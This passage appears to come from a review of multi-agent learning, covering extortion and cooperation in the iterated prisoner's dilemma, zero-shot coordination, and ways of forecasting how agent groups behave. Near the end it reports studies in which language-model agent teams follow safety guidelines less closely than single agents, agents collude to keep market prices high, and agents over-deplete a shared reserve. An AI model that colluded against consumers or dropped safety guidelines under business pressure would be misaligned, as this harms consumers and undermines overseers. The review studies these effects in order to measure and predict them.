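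Weis and colleagues found that learning agents trained against a mixed pool of fixed opponents and other learners converged on cooperation with each other across 10 training runs. The agents converged on defection when the researchers removed the fixed opponents. They also defected when the pool stayed mixed but the agents received information about the opponent at the start of each game, either the fixed opponent's probabilities or a signal that it was another learner.

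The result with identified opponents is especially informative because the agents met the same mix of opponents, and the only change was that they no longer had to work out who they were facing. An agent that knows its opponent's type can use one policy for learners and another for fixed opponents, so practice at adapting to fixed opponents needn't affect how it treats learners.

### Extortion

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation as a product of extortion, a type of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, define it by comparing what each player earns above the payoff for joint defection, $P$. If the extorter averages $u_1$ points a round and its co-player $u_2$, then

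$$u_1 - P = \chi\,(u_2 - P), \qquad \chi > 1$$

The extorter can enforce this relation whatever its co-player does. With the payoffs above, $P$ is 0. To earn three times as much as its co-player ($\chi = 3$), the extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates, and never after the co-player defects. These are the long-run results:

| Co-player cooperates | Extorter cooperates | Co-player earns | Extorter earns |
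|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 71% | 0.43 | 1.29 |

A co-player facing an extorter earns most by always cooperating. If it adapts to its own rewards, it is therefore vulnerable, because it will learn to cooperate and the extorter will get most of the benefit. A co-player that keeps defecting regardless can't be extorted, but both players then earn nothing.

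Two extorters do badly against each other. If both start by cooperating, each cooperates only 5/7 as often as the other did in the previous round, so after ten rounds they cooperate less than 4% of the time. Either could raise its long-run average payoff from 0 to 0.43 by always cooperating, so each has a reason to become more cooperative as long as the other still responds to cooperation.

An extorter also has to be slow to change. Once its co-player always cooperates, the extorter could earn 2 points a round by always defecting, but the co-player would then lose its reason to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two populations that evolved at different speeds and found that the slower one came to extort the faster one. In one case, the slower population received more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. Within a single large population, extorters did not last, but they helped cooperative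 strategies replace constant defection.

### Learning to influence another learner

Earlier researchers had built agents that deliberately influence how their co-players learn. An ordinary learner improves its return against its co-player's current policy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, an algorithm that improves an agent's return against the policy its co-player will have after one more learning step. A LOLA agent can therefore take into account that punishing defection will teach its co-player to cooperate. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat. It also points out that LOLA is inconsistent, because each LOLA agent assumes its co-player is an ordinary learner even when both use LOLA.

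In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) had an agent watch its co-player change over many successive games, so it didn't need to calculate the co-player's next learning step. These learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners, even if they started out always defecting. When two extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

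A group of only learning-aware agents stayed at defection because none of them could observe an ordinary learner responding to its actions. In a mixed group, joint defection was no longer an equilibrium. The partners therefore removed the outcome in which learners would otherwise get stuck, rather than only changing the basins of attraction.

Meulemans and colleagues had to divide their agents into ordinary learners, which updated their policies often, and learning-aware agents, which updated theirs slowly. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, each learning agent adapts both quickly within a game, by using its memory, and slowly between games, as its network weights change.

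### Testing the explanation in stages

Weis and colleagues tested each part of this explanation separately. They first trained an agent only against random fixed opponents. When they tested it against particular strategies, it worked out how to respond to each one within a single game. This supports the claim that varied partners teach an agent to adapt.

They then froze this agent's weights, so it could still adapt within a game but no longer learn between games, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. It earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point full cooperation would have given it, but more than the frozen agent earned.

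Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Within each game, the extorters' attempts to influence each other led to more cooperation. Weight updates then reinforced this change, and both became cooperative over the course of training.

These experiments show that each part of the process can happen, but they separate stages that overlap in the mixed pool, so Weis and colleagues also looked at agents partway through training in that pool. The agents began their games by trying to extort each other, and cooperation increased as the game went on. They mostly defected against fixed opponents that turned out not to reward cooperation. This fits the explanation, but it's weaker evidence than the staged experiments because the researchers only observed the agents.

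The agents' cooperation therefore depends on their partners. Each agent still maximises its own reward, and it cooperates with other learners because they respond in ways that make cooperation more rewarding. The result is no reason to expect the same agent to avoid exploiting a partner that can't retaliate.

### Predictive policy improvement

The agents in the staged experiments learned by predictive policy improvement (PPI), which Weis and colleagues introduced. A small recurrent network learns to predict what comes next in a game, including the agent's own actions, its rewards and the result of each round. This learning is self-supervised because recorded games supply the correct answers. The network first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed opponents.

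To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the total reward $\hat{Q}$ that would follow from each option. It then adjusts the network's prediction $p$ of its own next action:

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(x,a)}$$

Here $x$ is the history of the game, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the estimated rewards affect the choice. Weis and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so each adjustment is small. If the network assigns equal probability to both actions but the estimated reward for cooperating is 10 points higher, the probability of cooperating rises from 50% to 52.5%.

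The agents play 20,000 games with the adjusted policy, and a fresh network then trains on these games and all earlier ones. It learns to predict the slightly improved behaviour, which the next adjustment can improve further. Training repeats this cycle for 30 phases. The simulated rounds include the co-player's likely reactions, so the agent can discover that defecting now will lose it points later.

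ICRL also learns by self-supervised prediction but uses no rewards. PPI predicts each agent's individual reward and chooses actions to increase it, so the cooperation doesn't come from giving the agents a shared goal.

PPI is a practical version of an idea from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), in which an agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts. Weis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, PPI has stable points at which further training would not improve any agent's predictions. These points need not be cooperative. If two agents always defect, their networks can predict every game perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if one of them cooperated, because neither ever tries it. The evidence that PPI leads to cooperation therefore comes from the experiments.

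### The same experiment with a standard algorithm

Weis and colleagues repeated the experiments with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that, like PPO, makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A2C agents don't simulate future rounds, but they also learned to cooperate in the mixed pool. They defected when there were no fixed opponents or when they knew who they were facing. The main result therefore doesn't require PPI.

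Removing the fixed opponents is also a cleaner test with A2C than with PPI. For PPI, Weis and colleagues also switched the initial training data from games between fixed opponents to games of purely random moves. That switch could explain part of PPI's collapse into defection, but not A2C's.

The staged experiments were less convincing with A2C. The agent that trained against a frozen opponent earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the PPI extorter, but its irregular play looked more like a complex way of exploiting that opponent than like extortion. When two such agents trained against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but some runs could later fall back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The mixed pool produced cooperation with both algorithms, but the evidence that extortion was the cause is much stronger for PPI.

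### Beyond one small game

The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, and both players see every move. An agent can learn a lot about its opponent by counting how often the opponent cooperates after each result. In a game such as Clean Up, where cooperation means leaving the orchard to clean a river, it is much harder to tell whether another player is cooperating, or responding to anything at all.

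The small networks may also have helped. In a game that always ends after 100 rounds, a player has no reason to cooperate in the last round, because nobody can punish it afterwards. If both players expect defection in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A larger network that learned to count rounds might not cooperate for as long.

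The fixed opponents came from a uniform distribution, which includes every strategy that depends only on the previous round. Agents in the real world will not meet such a uniform mix. If nearly all of an agent's training partners ignored its behaviour, the agent would have little reason to learn to adapt. The main experiment also used only an even split between learners and fixed opponents, so it doesn't show how many fixed opponents are needed.

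Meulemans and colleagues found some evidence in a richer game, CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up in which players can also temporarily freeze each other. After training in a mixed group, their learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods. With ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents left most of the cleaning to the other player. This supports the general idea, but the experiment still relied on separate fast and slow learners.

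*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language models can also influence how their co-players learn in simple repeated games. The models steered co-players towards exploitation in some games and mutual benefit in others, so the ability to influence another learner doesn't guarantee cooperation.

The same process could not easily arise in ICRL as Nimonkar and colleagues built it, because its agents have no memory of earlier observations. They could respond to a co-player's last move if they observed it, but they couldn't work out the co-player's strategy over the course of a game.

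### Teams that fail with strangers

Training partners also matter when all agents want the same outcome. Most cooperative agents learn through self-play, in which they train only with copies of themselves or with the same teammates throughout. They can settle on arbitrary conventions, like driving on the left, that work only if everyone follows them. The ICRL experiments tested agents with the teammates they had trained with, so the results don't show whether members of two separately trained teams could work together.

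*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together can agree on any of the nine and score 1. But two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They should both choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the others.

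Other-Play trains agents to coordinate without depending on arbitrary labels by giving each one a differently shuffled version of the game. An agent can't rely on its partner to choose "the third lever", because the third lever is different for each of them.

Hu and colleagues tested whether agents trained by self-play could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood it as "play your second card".

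Other-Play, which shuffled the colours, raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32 and hardly changed the score with training partners. Adding a task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable raised the score with agents from other runs to 22.07. With that task but without Other-Play, the score was 17.65, so shuffling the colours accounts for only part of the improvement. In a small test with 20 human players, the best Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and a self-play agent averaged 9.15.

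Other-Play needs someone to specify which parts of a game are interchangeable. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can also fail if two incompatible solutions are equally good, because it doesn't give agents a consistent way to choose between them. Small differences in programming seem to matter less. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 versions of Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative card game. Agents averaged 4.85 with partners from a different version and 4.89 with partners from separate runs of their own version.

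### Unfamiliar partners in 2026

Training with a greater variety of partners often isn't enough to make agents coordinate well with unfamiliar ones. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) reports results for Fictitious Co-Play, which uses this approach, on six layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2. Agents trained this way scored between 1 and 46 with partners from other runs. This was better than self-play on four of the layouts, but far below the 145 to 195 that self-play agents scored with their own partners.

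Variety may have worked better in the prisoner's dilemma because five probabilities were enough to describe every fixed opponent. A cooking game has far more possible conventions, and a training population can include only a few of them.

Chirra and colleagues got much better results by having language models write the policies as computer programs. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, test it in play with a copy of itself, and revise it. The model was told to make the program work well with partners that others had created independently. The finished program then played without the model's help. The table compares average scores for self-play and for programs written by one of the models, Claude Fable 5.1. "Strangers" are partners from separate runs of the same method.

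| Layout | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, strangers | Programs, own partner | Programs, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 231 | 218 |

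On two layouts, the self-play agents did better than the programs when paired with their own partners, but failed with unfamiliar ones. A team's score together is therefore a poor guide to how well its members will work with other partners.

The programs never played with programs from other runs during development. Varied partners may still have contributed, because Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its programs against, according to records of the work. The instructions made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest possible score with a copy of the same program, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies but had a larger gap between their scores with copies and with programs from other runs. More capable agents are therefore not automatically easier to work with.

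Programs written by separate runs of one language model are not fully independent, because the runs share everything the model learned beforehand. But programs written by different models also worked together, and on every Overcooked V2 layout and Yokai setting tested, they scored higher than the best earlier method did with unfamiliar partners. The models may also have encountered the game in training. Both Claude models could name all six layouts. GPT-6 Astra could name none, yet its programs still beat all the earlier methods in the main comparison. The programs also worked with unfamiliar partners on two new layouts, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results fully.

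The approach was less successful in Hanabi. With strangers, programs scored at most 19.5, or 21.1 when the models had a written description of conventions human players use. The best specialised methods scored more than 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write a program that tracks everything a long series of hints implies. The description made a larger difference when the partner was a bot that follows those conventions. With this bot, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 without the description and 20.25 with it. None of the specialised methods, which had no such description, scored above 6 with the same bot.

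## Predicting social behaviour before deployment

Predicting how a group of learning agents will treat one another involves four separate forecasts: whether they will succeed at their task, what kind of outcome will appear (such as cooperation, defection or a division of labour), how often each outcome will appear across repeated training runs, and what the agents will do with new partners. A method can be good at one of these forecasts and useless for another. In Hanabi, for example, self-play agents did very well with their training partners but failed with strangers, so the first result did not predict the second.

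Researchers have predicted agents' social behaviour from the payoffs, the structure of the task, recordings of behaviour and trials with the finished agents. The agents in these studies learned from rewards or were language models, so applying the results to teams trained with ICRL requires a further inference.

### Forecasts from the payoffs

The forecast that requires the least computation uses only the rules of the game and the settings of the learning algorithm. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) tries this for pairs of Q-learners that remember both players' last moves. It uses a method from evolutionary game theory, which models a population where the share of cooperators rises or falls with how well they do. The share moves like a ball on a hilly surface with valleys at full cooperation and full defection, and the deeper valley has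 the stronger pull.

The top of the hill between them is at the belief threshold $p$, the probability of meeting a grim trigger player above which grim trigger does better than always defecting. Schaefer's equations for the depths of the two valleys simplify to

$$\frac{\text{depth of cooperation}}{\text{depth of defection}} = \frac{(1-p)^3(1+p)}{p^3(2-p)}$$

Cooperation begins to appear when this ratio approaches a critical value:

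$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K(\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of random moves, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $K(\alpha)$ is a correction factor that Schaefer estimated from simulations. This factor rises from about 31 when $\alpha = 0.01$ to about 1,430 when $\alpha = 0.1$.

Take the usual payoffs with $R$ raised to 4, and $\gamma = 0.75$. Grim trigger then gains 8 points against another grim trigger player and loses 1 against a defector, so $p$ is 1/9 and the ratio is 301. The forecast depends on the agents' settings:

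| Learning rate and exploration | Critical value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.01 | 0.94 | Cooperation |
| Both 0.05 | 50 | Cooperation |
| Both 0.10 | 429 | Defection |

Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings, with 100 pairs of learners for each and a million rounds per pair. The study gives no hit rate, but its reported error in fitting $K(\alpha)$ implies that the predicted ratio was typically off by a factor of three to four. An error of that size could change the prediction in the last row of the table. Schaefer fitted the correction factor to the same simulations, so a good fit doesn't show how well the formula would predict new ones.

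The formula is most reliable when cooperation is well within the limit of stability. Near that limit, some slow learners cooperated where it predicted defection. The formula also applies only to strategies that return to cooperation after both players have defected. Schaefer found no comparable pattern when unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger also counted as cooperative, even though the formula is based on grim trigger's payoffs. Schaefer acknowledges that the link between the evolutionary model and these learners has no theoretical proof.

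Laboratory experiments with people are closer to an unseen test. Across 24 combinations of payoffs and discount factors, people's cooperation rates correlated with those of Q-learners in similar conditions at above 0.8. In one of these games, the formula predicted defection, while the simpler rule that people cooperate when $p$ is below 0.5 predicted cooperation. Fewer than half of the 20 players cooperated, which favours the formula, but this was the only game in which the two predictions differed.

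The formula predicts where cooperation becomes possible better than it predicts how often cooperation occurs. Agents that started with pessimistic value estimates cooperated less throughout, but cooperation became possible at roughly the same point.

Meylahn and Schäfer later derived a boundary from the stability of the equilibria, without fitting a correction factor. (Schäfer is the same researcher mentioned earlier under a different spelling.) They used it to classify combinations of settings as mostly cooperative or not, with macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of a method's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the method identifies, and macro F1 averages this over both classes.

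This is a fairer test than Schaefer's because the boundary didn't come from the simulations that Meylahn and Schäfer used to evaluate it. They apply it only to settings where behaviour settles into a steady pattern within the length of a simulation, and both studies cover only two identical learners with two actions each. Even in this simple case, knowing that cooperation and defection are both stable is little help in predicting how often each occurs, because the bounds that Martucci and colleagues proved for the cooperative basin run from 1/16 to 3/4.

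### Forecasts from the structure of the task

In a team with a shared goal, the open question is often whether the agents will divide up the work. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, propose that agents specialise when they can't usefully do the same thing at the same time. Their predictor for two agents is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

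where $f_i$ is the share of the total time that subtask $i$ takes. The speed-up $s_i$ is 2 if both agents can do the subtask at once and 1 if they can't.

Suppose two agents make soup, and cooking takes half the time and walking the other half. With two pots, each agent can make its own soup, and $S = 2$. With one pot, the cooking can't speed up, so $S = 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33$. If half of the walking also goes through a corridor that fits only one agent, $S$ falls to 1.14. A second agent that does every task now adds little, and it makes more sense for one agent to fetch ingredients while the other serves.

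Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this in 3,200 versions of the cooking game Overcooked. They measured specialisation on a scale from 0, where both agents perform the same mix of actions, to 1, where they have no actions in common. A classifier based on $S$ predicted whether a pair would be above or below 0.5 with 74.2% accuracy. But 74.9% of the pairs were above 0.5, so guessing "specialised" every time would have been slightly more accurate. The classifier still had some use in identifying generalists, since 46% of the pairs it labelled as generalists were correctly labelled, while only 25% of all pairs were generalists.

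The predictor did much better in a controlled experiment with kitchens of equal size. Average specialisation was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. The predictor's accuracy on a test set was 90.9%, compared with about 58% for always guessing "specialised". The published figures would fit a test set of only 22 kitchens, with two mistakes.

In a third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues enlarged the kitchen by adding empty space that the agents couldn't enter. This left the best strategy unchanged, but on a three-onion soup the average reward fell from 13.7 in the smallest layout to 6.5 in the largest. The best strategy was for both agents to do everything, but they rarely learned it. $S$ measures which strategy would be efficient, but agents don't always learn that strategy in training.

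Two features of the experiments limit what we can conclude from them about teams like those trained with ICRL. The agents received extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, during the first quarter of training. In the two main experiments, the analysis also covered only the best of five or ten runs in each kitchen, so the results describe the roles in successful teams but not how often training produces them.

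Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, start from the team's reward instead of the kitchen. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several goals. One function turns the agents' efforts on a goal into a score for that goal, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the team can get when agents may differ, minus the best it can get when all must divide their effort the same way. With two agents and two goals:

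| What the reward requires | Best identical agents | Best differing agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal needs at least one agent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every goal needs every agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One agent at one goal is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a goal's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lowest score. Two identical agents do best by splitting their effort evenly between the two goals, but two specialists do better if each puts all its effort into a different goal. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that diversity helps when the score for each goal favours concentrated effort and the team's reward favours even scores across goals.

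The theory had no parameters to fit, so the experiments tested it on new cases. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the trained agents' gains matched the predictions. In tag and a navigation game, the theory correctly predicted which rewards would favour diversity, though the size of the gain differed from the prediction in the navigation game.

These predictions compare the best possible policies, which training may not reach. They also depend on what agents can sense. When agents with identical networks could sense one another, they still took different roles, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. This is relevant to ICRL, whose agents share one network. Separate networks may still help a team find a solution. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) found that diverse teams were better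 at discovering cooperative solutions when rewards were sparse.

Neither predictor would have forecast the roles that ICRL's stalkers and zealots took, because both predictors assume that agents have the same abilities, and stalkers and zealots differ in range.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* uses measurable properties of a task to predict which way of coordinating AI agents will work best. Its model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. Because the model forecasts success, its accuracy doesn't show how the agents would treat one another if their interests diverged.

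### Reading goals from behaviour

An observer may be able to infer agents' goals by watching them. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a method for identifying which agents form a team and what each team's goal is.

Researchers first train a policy that takes a team and a goal as inputs. For each possible combination of team and goal, an observer then calculates how probable the observed actions would be under that policy. If one combination gives each of three actions a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.1, the three actions together are 216 times more probable under the first.

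The test used four agents in two teams of two. Each team stacked blocks in its own workspace and had 1,092 possible goals. With six ways of assigning agents to teams, there were 7,154,784 possible combinations. The method finds the best explanations without building most of these combinations, and it ran 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as an exhaustive search.

The observer's top hypothesis was correct by the end of every recording. It took 1.6 steps on average to identify the teams, but 6.4 steps to identify both the teams and their goals, in episodes that lasted 7.0 steps. When a fifth of the steps were random, it needed 7.2 of 8.4 steps. That would usually leave about one step to stop a team from reaching its goal.

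Even the early identification of teams may be partly due to the setup. Because each team has its own blocks, an agent that moves a block reveals which workspace it belongs to.

The method also needs an observer that sees the full state and every action, knows all the candidate goals, and has a policy trained in the same environment. The observer's score for one team can't depend on another team's goal, which would make rivals hard to interpret, since a rival often acts to obstruct another team. There were only five recordings at each noise level, and Thomas and colleagues describe the results as evidence about this environment rather than a broad benchmark.

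Access to an agent's network could provide earlier clues, since in the maze experiments with a single agent, editing which places resembled the goal changed where the agent went. Researchers would first need to show that this works for teams.

### Trials with unfamiliar partners

The most direct way to predict how agents will treat unfamiliar agents is to test them together. Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, made such tests systematic. Developers train a group of agents by any method they choose, and the suite then places some of them among background agents they did not encounter in training, in games that range from common-interest tasks to social dilemmas.

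Concordia, a later project, ran similar tests on language-model agents that interact in text. In a 2024 contest, entrants' agents had to find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners in negotiations and collective-action problems. The agents fell well short of cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

A good result in such a test generalises only to partners like those tested, as became clear when the language models' Hanabi programs played with a bot that followed human conventions.

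One unfamiliar agent can also change the result for everyone. In a fishing game from *Social Priors* (2026), replacing one of five language-model agents with a more prosocial or antisocial one had this effect. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and each month the agents choose their catches in private. The remaining stock then doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons. Each agent tries to maximise its own income over 12 months.

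If each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills completely. If one agent takes 20 and the others still take 10, the stock is 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third. The agents then want 60 tons in total, so they empty the lake, even though four of them have not changed how much they take.

A forecast has to cover how the other agents respond as well as how the newcomer behaves. *Social Priors* reports averages over three training seeds, with five simulations each. These runs give some idea of the variation, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often the fishery would collapse.

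### Language models with a shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed case, in which four copies of one language model act as households that produce and use electricity. Each can store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, draw from it, or reduce its own demand. Each agent's instructions are to keep its own electricity running. The agents can't communicate or see what the others contributed or withdrew.

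The reserve regrows like a fish stock, fastest at an intermediate level and more slowly when nearly full or nearly empty. The researchers kept demand the same and varied how fast the reserve regrew. They ran the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

All three models preserved the reserve when demand was at or below its maximum regrowth and overused it when demand was higher. With demand 20% above this maximum, the groups requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum regrowth during the first 12 rounds. By rounds 5 to 7, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it regrows fastest. The overuse defeated the agents' own objective by leaving them with less electricity in later rounds.

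Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used game theory to calculate what would happen to the reserve if a central planner managed it, and if four self-interested players each planned ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve survived in both cases. The result for self-interested players resembled the models' behaviour only when the players gave less weight to the future.

Forecasting behaviour from payoffs is very difficult without knowing how patiently the agents will act. The designers knew the rules exactly and had told each agent to look after its own supply, but they couldn't tell from the instructions how patient the models would be. They could estimate this from earlier runs, but the estimate might not hold for another resource or model.

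Market experiments show similar results, though many are small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that simulations of economic agents often have just two firms and fixed interaction rules. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) simulated five firms in three runs of 300 periods, with GPT-4 choosing how much each firm produced and invested. Prices ended up above the equilibrium level for competing firms, and every firm earned at least its equilibrium profit. The smallest firm earned more than twice its equilibrium profit because it expanded while the larger firms held back. Copies of the same model therefore behaved differently depending on their position in the market, and testing the model in one position would not have revealed this.

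Testers can't identify firms' strategies from high prices alone. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that prices can stay high because firms would punish a rival for undercutting them, or because firms have misread the market and wouldn't punish a price cut at all. Current profits can be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to make one firm cut its price and watch how the others react.

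### Testing one agent at a time

Developers usually test models individually, but several direct comparisons suggest that these tests often don't predict how a group of models will behave.

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of language-model agents with the same model working alone on 12 consulting and software development tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the guidelines less closely, so testing only the single agent would have underestimated the team's success and overestimated its compliance with the guidelines.

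Division of labour may be one reason teams behave differently from single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes agents that keep to their own part of a job, so that no agent looks after the safety of the whole. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have a coordinator write safety specifications for the entire system. The paper also warns that the gap between a team and a single agent on one task may not predict the gap on another.

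In earlier experiments, groups of language models that had to agree on a convention developed biases even when the individual agents had none. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds on these experiments and finds that the number of agents affects the outcome. Testing a small group may therefore not be enough to predict how a large one will behave.

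Magistrali and Shani (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*. They had groups of agents make decisions about alerts and added a minority that always argued for the same decision. Tests of individual agents predicted group decisions poorly, because alerts that an isolated agent judged almost identically led to very different group decisions. But by fitting a curve to how a group behaved without the minority, Magistrali and Shani could forecast how far the minority would shift the group's decisions.

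Magistrali and Shani made these forecasts before running the attacks, a test that most of the other methods lack. Their method still requires observing the group in action, and it may have faced an easier problem than a social dilemma. When they removed the adversaries, the groups drifted back towards their original behaviour, even after 30 rounds of pressure, which fits a system with one stable state. In a game where cooperation and defection are both stable, a temporary disturbance could have a permanent effect, and a smooth curve fitted to ordinary behaviour might not predict it.

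### How many runs are enough

When there are several stable outcomes, the simplest way to find out how often each appears is to repeat the training. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) uses 100 runs for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate to estimate the probability of cooperation. If half the runs end in cooperation, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

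Training large models is expensive, and many studies include only a few runs. If a bad outcome occurs in a share $q$ of all training runs, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. The table gives the highest value of $q$ for which this chance is at least 5%.

| Runs, all without a bad outcome | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
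| 299 | 1% |

Most of the ICRL experiments had five runs, and the main experiment by Weis and colleagues had ten. That is enough runs to show a large difference between methods, but too few to establish that a failure is rare.

A developer who deploys one trained network can avoid part of this problem by testing that network directly. Other seeds matter again once the developer retrains it. Running many games with the same network doesn't replace repeated training, because every game depends on what the network learned in a single training run.

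More runs also don't help if conditions change after the test. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the agents in a simulated market. Its measure of collusion was 36% with three patient language-model agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. When one patient agent faced a Q-learner, the figure was 2% if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. A forecast based on three agents would therefore have greatly overestimated collusion among five, and a test against a Q-learner that had stopped learning would have underestimated collusion with one that continued.

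Developers can also change the agents without retraining them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to increase profit. The agents' collusion became more stable and carried over to similar markets that the procedure hadn't used. A company could run a procedure like this for ordinary commercial reasons, and its earlier safety tests would then cover only the agents with their old instructions.

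The training population also affects social behaviour, as the experiments with mixed pools of opponents showed, so a forecast made before training needs to specify that population.

### What a useful forecast would contain

A prediction that agents "will cooperate" is hard to check and easy to misapply. A useful forecast would define its outcomes in terms of something measurable and give each a probability. For a shared energy reserve, it might look like this, with invented numbers:

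| Conditions | Reserve stays above half for 30 rounds | Reserve falls below half but recovers | Reserve collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of the tested model, demand below maximum regrowth | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| The same, demand 10% above maximum regrowth | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| One copy replaced by a different model | No forecast | No forecast | No forecast |

The forecast should also include the number of training runs behind each row, the range of uncertainty, and the version of the agents' instructions. If the agents keep learning, the forecast needs an end date or a rule for when to test again. For outcomes that look alike but have different causes, it should predict both a level and a reaction, such as what the other firms will do if one cuts its price.

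Forecasters can then check their probabilities against results from groups they haven't used before. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if cooperation occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Someone who gives cooperation a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. If cooperation occurs nine times out of ten, that forecaster averages 0.09, while someone who always says 50% averages 0.25. Using the score on the same set of new cases would make forecasts from payoffs, task structure and group trials comparable.
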